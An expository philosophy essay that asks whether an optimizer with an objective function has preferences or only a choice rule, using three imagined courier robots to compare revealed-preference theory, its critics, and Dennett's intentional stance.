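# Does an optimizer with an objective function have preferences, or only a choice rule?

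## Objective functions, choice rules and preferences

An optimizer picks, from the options open to it, the one that scores highest on some function, called its objective function. Examples include a navigation program that looks for the quickest road and a chess program that looks for the strongest move. Many people would say that such a program prefers the road or move it picks. Economists routinely talk this way, because in much of economics a preference is just a ranking that fits a pattern of choices. Philosophers usually mean more by the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent rates one thing above another, typically with a view to what to do. Whether an optimizer has preferences in any such sense, or only a choice rule, depends on what a preference requires beyond picking the top-scoring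 option.

### Three couriers that choose alike

A delivery robot carries hot soup across a campus. It has three routes, and its designers score each of them by a formula:

score = −(minutes) − 0.2 × (risk of a spill, in percent)

One percentage point of risk therefore counts for as much as twelve seconds of delay.

| Route | Minutes | Risk of a spill | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 20% | −8 |
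| Medium | 6 | 5% | −7 |
| Long | 9 | 0% | −9 |

On some days, building work closes one or two routes. The robot takes Medium whenever Medium is open, and it takes Short when only Short and Long are open. At least three different machines could behave like this.

The table courier stores a list with one row for every set of open routes. Its designers calculated the scores beforehand and entered only the winning route in each row, so the machine's memory contains no travel times, risks or formula. It finds the row that matches the open routes and drives the route listed there.

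The planning courier stores the minutes, the risks and the formula. Before each delivery, it computes the score of every open route, compares the scores and takes the route with the highest one.

The trained courier runs on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. The designers trained the network only on the figures in the table above. During training, it chose routes from different sets, a scoring program rated each choice, and a learning procedure adjusted the numbers to make high-scoring choices more likely. Once the network picked the best route from every set, the designers deleted the scoring program.

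Someone who only watched the deliveries could not tell the three machines apart, because with these figures they always make the same choices. Their choices may differ if a risk figure changes.

### Terms from choice theory and reinforcement learning

A menu is a set of options available at one time. A choice rule specifies which option the system takes from each menu, but not why. The argmax of a function over a menu is the option, or options, with the highest score. All three couriers follow the same choice rule, which always selects the argmax of the score, but only the planning courier computes a score when choosing.

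Formally, a preference relation is a ranking, written x ≽ y when x is at least as good as y. If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, x ranks strictly above y; if both hold, the two tie. Economists normally assume that the relation is complete, meaning that x ≽ y or y ≽ x holds for any two options, and transitive, meaning that x ≽ y and y ≽ z together give x ≽ z. A utility function u represents the relation when u(x) ≥ u(y) holds in exactly the cases where x ≽ y does. For a finite set of options, one such function assigns each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. Medium then gets 3, Short 2 and Long 1. Any other numbers in the same order would represent the relation equally well, so as long as the couriers choose among fixed routes, only the order of their scores of −7, −8 and −9 can affect a choice.

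None of this yet involves an attitude. "At least as heavy as" is a complete and transitive relation among stones, and weight in kilograms represents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing preferences in the ordinary sense of comparative likings with the use of a preference relation to order things by any property with the right structure. An economist who writes that the couriers' choices "have a utility representation" is making the second kind of statement, which leaves open whether the couriers like one option more than another.

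The trained courier is described in terms from reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a system learns through trial and error from a numerical signal. The reward function produces this signal by scoring what the system does, and so steers the training. The policy is the mapping from situations to actions that the system follows. The value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas uses the example of making coffee to distinguish reward from value. Only drinking the coffee is rewarding in itself, but grinding the beans has a high value because it is a step towards the coffee. In the couriers' task, each delivery is one choice followed by one score, so the value of a route is the same as its reward.

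Training and running are separate stages, and much confusion about machine "goals" comes from conflating them. In artificial systems, as Haas notes, the researcher designs the reward to communicate what the system should achieve. During training, the learning procedure uses the reward function to adjust the network. Afterwards the policy alone determines what the system does, which is why the trained courier kept delivering soup by the same routes after its designers had deleted the score. "The trained courier's objective" can therefore mean either the function the designers used or something inside the finished network, which may contain no such thing. The planning courier's objective is not ambiguous in this way, because the courier evaluates its formula at every delivery.

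### Why an argmax comes free

It is tempting to think that maximizing something is already an achievement, and that a system which maximizes must be at least partway to having preferences. A two-line construction shows otherwise. Take any choice rule whatever, and write c(A) for the option that it picks from menu A. Now define

U(x, A) = 1 if x = c(A), and 0 otherwise.

In every menu, U gives the option that the rule picks a score of 1 and every other option a lower score, so the rule is the argmax of U. The proof assumes nothing about the chooser, so it also works for a list of routes drawn at random, one for each menu.

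U depends on the menu as well as on the option. The short route may score 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday because a third route has opened. Writing U down requires already knowing which option will be chosen from every menu, so U can't be used to predict those choices.

One can measure how much an explanation of a choice rule relies on changing the ranking from menu to menu. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) asked how many fixed rankings are needed to account for a choice rule if each menu can use whichever ranking fits. Suppose a faulty courier takes Medium when all three routes are open, Short from Short and Medium, Medium from Medium and Long, and Long from Short and Long. No single ranking produces this pattern, because Medium beats Short in the full menu but loses to it in the smaller one. Two rankings are enough. Medium over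 Short over Long accounts for the first and third menus, and Long over Short over Medium accounts for the other two. Kalai and colleagues proved that N − 1 rankings are always enough for N options, and that the share of choice rules that can manage with fewer shrinks to zero as N grows. An explanation that needs almost as many rankings as there are options explains very little, so when there are many options, most choice rules have no informative explanation of this kind.

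Policies in reinforcement learning are in the same position. Let π be any deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same situation, and let the reward for action a in situation s be

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π gets a reward of 1 at every step, the most any step offers. A system that departs from π in some situation it meets gets 0 there and ends up with less, so π is optimal for R. For example, the policy of a robot that drives in circles until its battery dies is optimal for a reward function that rewards driving in circles. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a slightly more general version of this proof that also covers policies that act partly at random. It assigns a reward of 0 to any action the policy sometimes takes and −1 to any action it never takes. For a deterministic policy, the construction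 makes that policy the only optimal one.

Everything that can count as choosing therefore maximizes some objective function, so saying that a system does this is informative only if the function is restricted in some way.

### One ranking for every menu

The oldest restriction on choice in economics is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires choices to be consistent from one menu to the next. Let C(A) be the set of options that the chooser is willing to take from menu A, which may include more than one option if there are ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the axiom in this form: if x and y are both in A and x is in C(A), then for every menu B that contains x, if y is in C(B), x is in C(B) too. For a chooser that always picks exactly one option, this means that if it picks x from a menu that also contains a different option y, it never picks y from a menu that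 contains x.

The couriers face four menus with a real choice in them, and the check takes a minute.

| Open routes | Choice | What the choice excludes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Short, Medium, Long | Medium | Taking Short or Long where Medium is open |
| Short, Medium | Medium | Taking Short where Medium is open |
| Medium, Long | Medium | Taking Long where Medium is open |
| Short, Long | Short | Taking Long where Short is open |

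Medium is open in the first three menus, and the couriers take it each time. Short and Long are both open in the first and last menus, and the couriers take Long in neither, so they satisfy the axiom. The faulty courier breaks it in its first two menus.

The weak axiom matters because choices satisfy it if and only if one complete and transitive ranking accounts for all of them, a theorem that *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2023) traces to Kenneth Arrow (1959) and Amartya Sen (1971). Suppose the pairwise choices ran in a circle, with Short over Medium, Medium over Long and Long over Short. The chooser must still take something when all three routes are open. If it takes Short, it violates the axiom, because Long is also open and it chose Long over Short from the pair. Taking Medium or Long violates the axiom in the same way, because Short beat Medium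 and Medium beat Long. A circle therefore always breaks the axiom, and choices without circles form a ranking. The argument needs the three-route menu, because choices between pairs alone can form a circle without violating the axiom.

The weak axiom excludes most choice rules. With three routes and one choice from each menu, there are 24 possible choice rules, and 6 of them come from a ranking. With four routes, there are 20,736 rules, and 24 come from a ranking. Satisfying the weak axiom is therefore a real regularity, unlike merely being the argmax of some function.

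How strict the test is depends on how one describes the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the basket but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Her choices violate the axiom if the options are described as "apple", "orange" and "nothing". The violation disappears if "the last piece of fruit" and "an apple that leaves an orange for others" count as different options, which most people would think the better description. But if the description of an option may mention anything about the menu, every choice rule passes, because each can trivially be described as maximizing some function. Someone has to decide which features of a menu may legitimately matter to the chooser, and the choices alone are not enough to decide it.

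In reinforcement learning, it is easy to find a reward function that ranks a given policy highest, but there may be none that produces a given ranking of all the policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives an example with two states and two actions, which allow four deterministic policies. These policies have 24 strict orders, or 12 if an order and its reverse count as one. Reward functions can produce only 6 of those 12.

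In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) challenge the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. Drawing on a result by Michael Bowling and colleagues, they explain that a standard reward function can capture a preference relation over outcomes only if the relation satisfies five axioms. Four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for choice under risk, and the fifth concerns timing. One of the four, completeness, requires an agent to prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. An agent for whom happiness and justice were not comparable would therefore have goals that no such reward function can express.

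### What a fixed objective leaves open

One might now think that the weak axiom, or something like it, marks the line between preferring and merely following a rule. Physics gives a reason for caution. When a ray of light passes from a point in air to a point in glass, it bends at the surface, and the University of Virginia's *Fermat’s Principle of Least Time*, a physics lecture, states the rule that fixes its path: by any other path the light would take longer. The lecture borrows Richard Feynman's comparison with a lifeguard who has to reach a swimmer some way along the shore. Because running is faster than swimming, the quickest path covers extra ground on the sand. (Strictly, the travel time is stationary, which means that small changes of path barely alter it, and in special cases it is not a minimum.)

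Travel time accounts for light's path between any two points and through any two materials, so it is a much less contrived objective than the faulty courier's. When Pierre de Fermat proposed the principle of least time in 1662, the Cartesian Claude Clerselier immediately objected that it would credit nature with knowledge. Wave theory later answered the objection by explaining the path without anything that compares travel times. Light spreads over all the neighbouring paths, and near the quickest one the waves arrive in step and reinforce each other.

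A soap film stretched across a wire frame similarly shrinks, because surface tension pulls on every patch of it, until no small change of shape would reduce its area further. "The film minimizes its area" is a convenient summary of where these forces balance. The resting shape is a local minimum, and a smaller surface may exist. According to computer-science folklore, a film between two glass plates with pegs between them finds the shortest network of lines connecting the pegs, a problem that is very hard for computers when there are many pegs. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* examines this claim and finds no reason to doubt the standard view that films have no such power.

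Hardly anyone concludes that light prefers quick paths or that soap prefers small surfaces. One possible reply is that light has no menu and so makes no choices. The couriers do have menus, but it is not obvious why that should matter so much, since the table courier "chooses" by reading a row. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, considered such a machine, a robot that receives a description of a choice problem and returns an option. They argued that if one ranking fit the robot's choices, this would have no mental meaning. It would only mean that the robot's choice doesn't depend on how the problem is presented. For example, the robot would end up on Medium whether it was offered all three routes at once or was first asked whether it would take Long and then offered the rest.

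Rubinstein and Salant offer a stronger case, in which a person with clear desires consistently brings about what he wants least, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb. His choices satisfy the weak axiom, but the ranking they fit is the reverse of his real one. They take the case to show that behavioural preferences, which describe choices, can differ completely from mental preferences, which are attitudes. A committed behaviourist would reply that the case assumes the distinction it is supposed to prove. People can agree that choices are consistent and still disagree about preference. Some of them, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, class machines with plants and institutions, which can show orderly choice without having any states of mind.

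An optimizer picks the argmax of some objective function, and there are six main answers to what more, if anything, must be true for it to prefer what it picks. Economists in the revealed-preference tradition hold that preference consists only in choices that fit one ranking, so on their view every one of the couriers prefers Medium. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has preferences if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dispositional theories require a tendency to bring about an outcome, and this tendency must shift in the right way when the system's beliefs change or when what it must give up changes. Other theorists look for an internal state that represents the objective and helps to produce the choice, which the planning courier has and the table courier lacks. Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly, whose work Haas lists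 among the philosophical uses of reinforcement learning, connect desire with the way reward drives learning, which makes the trained courier's past relevant. The most demanding answer is that preferring requires evaluation, feeling or having something at stake, so a machine to which nothing matters could choose flawlessly without preferring anything.

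## Preference as consistent choice

The revealed-preference view sets the weakest requirement for having preferences. On this view, a system has preferences if a single ranking fits everything it chooses, and the ranking describes those preferences completely. Economists developed the view with shoppers in mind, and only some of their reasons for it apply to machines.

### From utility to choices

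In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to explain what people buy without mentioning utility or preference. Economists widely believed that utility couldn't be measured, and Samuelson thought this left economics on weak empirical foundations, as Beck recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024). Samuelson started instead from the weak axiom, which restricts observable purchases, and derived from it much of what utility theory implied about demand. Hendrik Houthakker derived the rest in 1950 from a stronger axiom. Although the project began as an attempt to get rid of utility, in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices.

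Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, gives an invented example of how such a technique works. Researchers repeatedly offer a man called Conor two bundles of Coke and Pepsi, and find that he always takes the bundle with the higher value of

α ln(cans of Coke) + (1 − α) ln(cans of Pepsi)

where ln is the natural logarithm and α is 2/3. The same formula fits a woman called Rose if α is 1/4. Now suppose that both of them face a new choice, between eight Cokes with two Pepsis and four cans of each. For Conor, the formula gives about 1.62 for the first bundle and 1.39 for the second, so he should take the first. For Rose it gives 1.04 and 1.39, so she should take the second. One number per person predicts choices among any number of bundles, and the prediction uses no information about thirst, taste or anything else in the chooser's head.

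### Mindless economics

Some economists concluded that they could leave the mind out of economics. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) responded to neuroeconomists who use evidence about the brain to criticize standard economic models. They accept that psychology can inspire new models, as the economics blog Noahpinion (2015) notes, but deny that brain science can refute a model, because economic models are about choices, not brains. A mixed review on Econlib (2006) grants the logic, comparing it to the fact that a discovery about cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But the reviewer objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics and brain science separate by definition.

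Clarke accepts this position's idea that economists who assign preferences to people are using a shorthand for facts about choices. To go with this idea, Clarke defines a technical sense of preference in which Eve weakly prefers x to y if there is at least one circumstance, even one that never arises, in which she would choose x when she could also have had y. Clarke rejects several of the position's other ideas, including the claims that only data about choices can count for or against an economic model and that economists can observe choices without relying on any psychological theory.

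The shorthand still allows evidence from other sciences. In the soft-drink example, the researchers might discover that the skin's electrical response to a drink of Coke predicts α. They could then test their model with skin measurements, which are cheaper than a year of experiments. But a psychologist's report that people rarely choose what they most desire would not refute the model, because α describes choices, not desires.

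Clarke also imagines Adam, who sometimes compulsively buys kitchenware that he neither uses nor enjoys, although he would much rather rent films. A model that gives Adam a taste for kitchenware may describe his shopping correctly while being wrong about his mind. An economist should accept the model for predicting how a tax will change Adam's spending, but reject it for understanding Adam.

This is a good defence of a way of speaking, but it doesn't support the claim that there is nothing to find beyond choices. In Adam's case there clearly is, and Clarke agrees with most philosophers that everyday preferences are more than facts about choices. Clarke's definition even depends on everyday preferences. To exclude far-fetched circumstances, it counts only those in which the agent's everyday preferences are the same as they actually are. If a courier has no everyday preferences, this rule can't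 determine which imaginary deliveries count.

### Black boxes and finely described options

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, offers a more ambitious defence. People choose out of habit, impulse, a sense of obligation or careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. An economist who treats the causes of choice as a black box can apply one theory to all of them. The theory has also proved useful for rats, pigeons and non-human primates, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. According to Thoma, the theory requires only that choosers respond consistently to what they believe or register about their situation.

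The courier robots show the appeal of defining preference as consistent choice. Suppose a dispatcher has to schedule deliveries around the robots' routes. If preferring a route required a particular inner process, the dispatcher would have to inspect the inside of each robot before saying which route it preferred, and nothing found there would change the schedule.

Thoma's more original argument is that a ranking fits a real person's choices only if it ranks very long descriptions of the options. Thoma drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available on both days, because the second day has an important meeting that coffee would make more nerve-racking. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", no strict ranking fits these choices. One does fit if the options are "tea on the day of an important meeting", "coffee on a quiet day" and so on. To cover other mornings, the descriptions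 would also have to mention how good the tea is, whether the milk is running out and how much time there is.

But someone half asleep who makes coffee on a quiet day is thinking about coffee, and has probably never compared "coffee on a morning with no meeting, plenty of milk and time to spare" with the corresponding tea. If the preferences in economic models were mental evaluations, they would be evaluations that people mostly don't make. If they are just choices, the model still fits her. Thoma adds that consistency doesn't require conscious weighing either. Inconsistent choosers risk accepting a series of trades that leaves them worse off for certain, so evolution or learning could instil consistent habits without such weighing. The table courier is the extreme case, since its designers did all the weighing and it stores only the results.

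Beck replies that one can keep the black box and still treat preferences as mental states. Functionalists identify a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, not by what it is made of. Economic theory, rather than everyday talk about desires, could specify this causal role for preferences. The whole mechanism that leads to coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings could then count as the preference, even if the person is aware of only part of it.

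This removes much, though not quite all, of the advantage that Thoma claims for the behavioural reading. A revealed-preference theorist can still attribute a preference to the table courier without asking whether a list of routes plays the right causal role, as a functionalist must.

### False beliefs

The best-known objection is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. The philosopher Francesco Guala illustrates it with two men, Tony and Vincent, who both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, a leading critic of the revealed-preference view, concludes from such cases that preferences are subjective states that produce choices only in combination with beliefs.

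Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes in reply that economists should describe the options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs about them. They should also include any feature the agent perceives if its presence or absence would change the choice. On this account, Tony chose from a menu that didn't include Vesuvio, so his choice doesn't reveal how he ranks it, which is the right result. Preference is still choice, and beliefs matter only for specifying what the agent is choosing between.

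Hausman argues that the concession creates more problems than it appears to. Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, although they seem to, so an observer can't tell from their behaviour what either man chose. It is also hard to find out what Tony believes without assumptions about what he wants. If he walks past Vesuvio, he may think that it is closed or he may dislike the food. Thoma could respond that economists can use information about beliefs without a theory of where it comes from.

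Beck's objection is more fundamental. Tony presumably believes many things about Vesuvio, such as the colour of its door, that Thoma's rule leaves out because they make no difference to his choice. The obvious explanation of why other features do make a difference is that Tony's preferences depend on them. If so, anyone who applies the rule is implicitly using information about his motives. Thoma's position is still coherent, but it loses much of Samuelson's original motivation, which was to rely only on observable choices.

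The objection is less damaging for simple machines. Suppose a courier's broken sensor reports that Medium is closed, so the courier takes Short. A passer-by who sees that Medium is open would see a violation of the weak axiom. An engineer could restore the ranking by reading the sensor log and describing the menu as the courier registered it. This requires looking inside the machine, but a sensor reading is much less than a belief in the ordinary sense.

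### Outcomes that nobody chooses between

Hausman also argues that people have preferences among outcomes they never get to choose between. For instance, voters prefer one winner to another, although no single voter chooses who wins. The problem is most serious in game theory, because a player's best move often depends on how they rank outcomes that only the opponent can bring about.

Rubinstein and Salant give an example with two players who each pick a or b. Both players like it best if they both pick a, second best if they both pick b, and least if they pick differently. When the second player picks a, the first player's choice reveals that (a, a) is better than (b, a), and when the second player picks b, it reveals that (b, b) is better than (a, b). No choice by the first player can reveal that (a, a) is better than (b, b), because the second player would also have to switch. Economists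 need this comparison to call (b, b) the worse outcome for both. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Schipper (2009) concludes more generally, against Gul and Pesendorfer, that standard economics has content which no choice procedure can reveal.

The natural reply is to count the choices that people would make if they had the chance. Counting only actual choices would lead to absurd results anyway. If preferring x to y meant never choosing y when x is available, a woman who has never had to choose between toast and bran flakes would prefer each to the other.

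Hausman answers that a hypothetical choice is a prediction, not a choice. To make the prediction, an economist has to assume that the woman already has a disposition to take the toast if she believed she faced the choice, and a disposition that depends on a belief is already a mental preference. Beck uses another of Guala's examples to show how evidence other than choices can bear on such predictions. Tony and Vince both give nothing towards a Christmas fair. Tony expects that nobody else will give and regrets that there will be no fair, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret is a reason to expect that he would give if his neighbours did, even before anyone has seen him do it. If preferences are just patterns of choice, it is hard to explain why regret should be evidence about them.

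For machines, the hypothetical choice may not exist. Suppose that the building work on campus could end tomorrow or last another week. A human courier would probably prefer it to end tomorrow, so that Medium stays open. The table courier has no row for this choice, and no fact about the machine determines what it would pick. On the revealed-preference view, it has preferences only among the options on its menus. Some theorists, including Guala, accept that preferences are dispositions and deny that only creatures with minds can have them.

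### "Because I preferred it"

If a preference for Medium is only a pattern of taking Medium, then "it took Medium because it preferred Medium" seems to mean that it took Medium because it takes Medium. Vredenburgh (2019) responds in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that we can explain something without finding its cause, by showing how it fits into a larger pattern, as a single value of α does for Conor's purchases. The economist Ian Little made a similar point in 1949 when he wrote that a map of England explains the terrain, even though the map-maker drew it using only the terrain.

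Thoma adds that treating preferences as mental states hardly helps explain choices. Suppose a child swaps one picture card for another and, when an adult asks why, answers "because I preferred it". Even if the child is truthfully reporting an inner evaluation, the adult has learned almost nothing. The adult wanted to know what the child liked about the card, perhaps that it completed a set or would help in a later game. Such likings apply to many choices, and one can infer them from a pattern of choices without first assuming an inner ranking of fully described options. This is a fair point against Hausman, but in making it Thoma concedes that there is something further to find, namely the likings.

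Beck holds that preferences do causally explain choices, and asks what would happen if someone changed one choice and nothing else. For example, if a technician pushes the planning courier down Long one morning, it will still take Medium the next time it is free to choose, because the push didn't change the formula. Changing the formula, however, can change many later choices at once. The choices therefore have a common cause separate from them, and an earlier choice doesn't cause a later one merely because both fit the same ranking.

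According to Beck, a ranking also tells us more if it describes a mechanism. Suppose that economists observe Thoma only on quiet days. "Coffee over tea" then fits every choice they have seen, but it is false as a claim about the mechanism and will wrongly predict Thoma's choice on the day of the next meeting. Beck concludes that preferences are states that cause choices and are distinct from them. Economists can keep the techniques that grew out of Samuelson's work, as long as they use them to infer preferences and don't mistake the pattern of choices for the preference.

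### Consistent by what standard?

The objections so far assume that we can tell consistent choices from inconsistent ones. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can never tell from the choices alone and must refer to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Erna, the polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple but takes it when there is also an orange, is a version of Sen's example. Her choices make sense to anyone who knows her manners.

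The faulty courier's choices have the same form. It takes Short when only Short and Medium are open, but Medium when Long is open too. I called it faulty only because I judged it by what the designers wanted.

The same two choices would be correct if they had wanted it to avoid Medium whenever Long is closed, to leave room for repair vehicles.

A revealed-preference theorist can try to handle both cases with Thoma's rule about describing options. The guest responds to whether an apple is the last piece of fruit, so the description should mention it, and the guest's choices then fit a consistent ranking without any reference to manners. But the faulty courier responds to whether Long is open, so the same rule adds that to the description too, and "Medium with Long open" and "Medium with Long closed" become different options. If every such feature of the menu counts, no option appears on two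 menus and no choice rule can fail the test. For the test to rule anything out, someone has to decide which features are legitimate reasons for choosing differently, and that is the outside standard Sen has in mind.

### Optimizing and being rational

Economists often treat choices that fit a ranking as a sign of rationality, which can make the revealed-preference view look more demanding than it is. Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000) separates fitting a ranking from being rational. In a 1954 experiment by Kenneth May, 62 people chose between pairs of possible spouses who differed in intelligence, beauty and fortune. Seventeen of them chose in a circle, picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. May attributed this to their choosing whichever candidate was better on two of the three qualities, which is a reasonable rule but can produce circular choices. No single ranking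 fits their choices, but it would be odd to conclude that they had no preferences about whom to marry.

For Mongin, cases like this show only that a rational person need not optimize. The argument that an optimizer need not be rational is based on the time and effort it takes to find the best option. A careful optimizer should first work out how much calculation is worthwhile, but that is another optimization problem that takes time and effort, so the same question arises again, without end. Mongin uses a simple model of a firm to argue that optimizing is positively irrational in some circumstances, but admits that the result depends on the model's assumptions. The planning courier's formula, for example, deducts points for minutes on the road but not for minutes spent calculating. This hardly matters with three routes, but with millions the calculation could take so long that the soup went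 cold.

### The verdict on the couriers

On the revealed-preference view, all three couriers prefer Medium to Short and Short to Long. This verdict relies on a thin sense of "choose". Clarke points out that choosing lobster may mean making movements that one knows or intends will bring lobster, or just making movements that do bring it. The couriers certainly choose in the second sense. If choosing requires knowledge or intention, we would have to show that the couriers have it before their deliveries could reveal any preference.

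In the thin sense, the attribution is true and useful. It compresses four menus into one ranking, which the dispatcher can use to predict which route each robot will take when building work closes the others. It doesn't explain how the robot arrives at the route, or predict what it will do if the risk of a spill on Medium rises to 30 percent. The planning courier would then score Medium at −12 and switch to Short once it had the new figure, while the table courier would keep taking Medium until someone rewrote its list.

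## Preference as what best predicts behaviour

On the revealed-preference view, a system can have preferences even if knowing them is no use to anyone. On Daniel Dennett's view, it has them only if we can also predict it better by treating it as a rational agent, with beliefs and desires, than by describing it in some other way. Since this account includes beliefs, it can explain the behaviour of Tony, who avoids his favourite pizzeria because he wrongly thinks it is closed. But as with revealed preference, what the system is made of makes no difference.

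### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a chess player could predict a computer's next move. From the physical stance, the player applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state. This would be hopelessly laborious for a working computer, but it is the right way to predict that an unplugged machine will do nothing. From the design stance, the player assumes that every part works as designed and follows the program step by step. From the intentional stance, the player assumes that the computer has information about the board and the goal of winning, and works out the most reasonable move for it to make.

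Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's only real hope of winning was to take the intentional stance. Dennett remarks that an opponent could refuse to take it, but would then lose. The choice of stance is practical, and the same person might take the physical stance to repair the machine and the design stance to improve it. Dennett thought it was misplaced to worry about whether the computer "really" had beliefs and desires, because the predictions would be the same whatever one called the things attributed to it.

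Ten years later, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) made the bolder claim that anything is a believer in the fullest sense of the word if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. The observer first decides to treat the object as rational, then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and finally predicts that it will act on them. For people, the basic desires include survival, food and comfort. The word "ought" matters because it means the observer doesn't infer desires from behaviour alone.

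Dennett applies the strategy widely. He describes a clam as keeping its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed, and a thermostat as turning off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. An electrician explained to him that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking the second best. If lightning has no preferences, a few successful predictions can't be enough for a system to count as having them.

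### What a thermostat wants

The computer scientist John McCarthy had already defended such talk about simple machines. McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what we know about its state. When the philosopher John Searle asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, McCarthy replied that it had three beliefs: that the room was too hot, too cold or just right (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air*, 2024). gigasquid (2012), in the programmer's blog series *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks*, adds that the thermostat has a single goal, that the room should be OK.

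There is a serious case for ascribing beliefs to machines, although Searle told the story as a joke at McCarthy's expense. An engineer who has a machine's whole program may still be unable to observe its current state, and a full simulation may be far too slow to help. "It thinks the room is cold" can then be the most convenient way to report what the engineer does know. Agent Communications Vault's summary of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* distinguishes two conditions. An ascription is legitimate if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone predict, repair or improve the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat may be legitimate but barely useful, since anyone can predict what it will do from the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, heat".

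Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* turns this into a requirement. A hungry animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and probably no single chemical mechanism covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. The description "It wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" groups these cases together, and so allows predictions that we couldn't otherwise make. In a thermostat, one mechanism already covers every case in which it "wants" warmth, so describing it as having a goal does not unify the cases any further.

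### Real patterns

Critics pressed Dennett to say whether beliefs and desires were real or just useful fictions, since prediction seems to be a fact about the predictor. Dennett (1991) answers in *Real Patterns* with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

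A chess computer can also be built in John Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. This one rule determines everything that happens. A grid of roughly ten trillion cells could hold a general-purpose computer programmed to play chess. Someone could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells, thousands of times over. Someone who recognized the chess program could instead look for the best move, and would usually be right after a moment's thought. Dennett concludes that the second person has found something real in the grid. The machine need not contain the sentence "I want to win" for this to be true, just as the principles of aerodynamics explain the shape of a bird's wing without being written anywhere in the bird.

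A critic could still object that the pattern may come from a contrived interpretation of the machine. Millhouse (2021) therefore proposes a stricter test, in which a short program must be able to compute the interpretation, translating the machine's physical states into the pattern. An interpretation that needs a huge lookup table fails, even if the resulting pattern is neat.

### Agents and devices

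If the question is which description predicts better, it should be possible to calculate the answer. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do so with Bayes' rule. A device model describes a system by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent model describes it by a goal that it pursues more or less efficiently. If the observer starts by giving the two equal odds, then

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

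Suppose a robot makes ten choices. The goal model assigned each one a probability of 0.9 in advance, and the device model assigned each 0.6. Each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the goal model by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a single choice is weak evidence. If the two models start out equally likely, the odds after ten choices are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, which is a probability of about 98%.

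Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agent model allowed four goals, one for each balloon, and some proportion of mistakes. Their device model chose each move from the previous move and whatever was in the cell ahead. The odds in the table follow from the likelihoods they report.

| What the triangle did | Better model | Odds |
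|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Followed the walls | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The fourth row is encouraging because it shows that a system can waste almost half its steps and still look as if it has a goal. But the results depend heavily on which goals the observer allows. Staying near the walls was not one of the four allowed goals, so the wall-follower could not count as an agent with that aim. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It was classified as an agent when the agent model allowed changes of goal, but without them the comparison would have favoured the device model.

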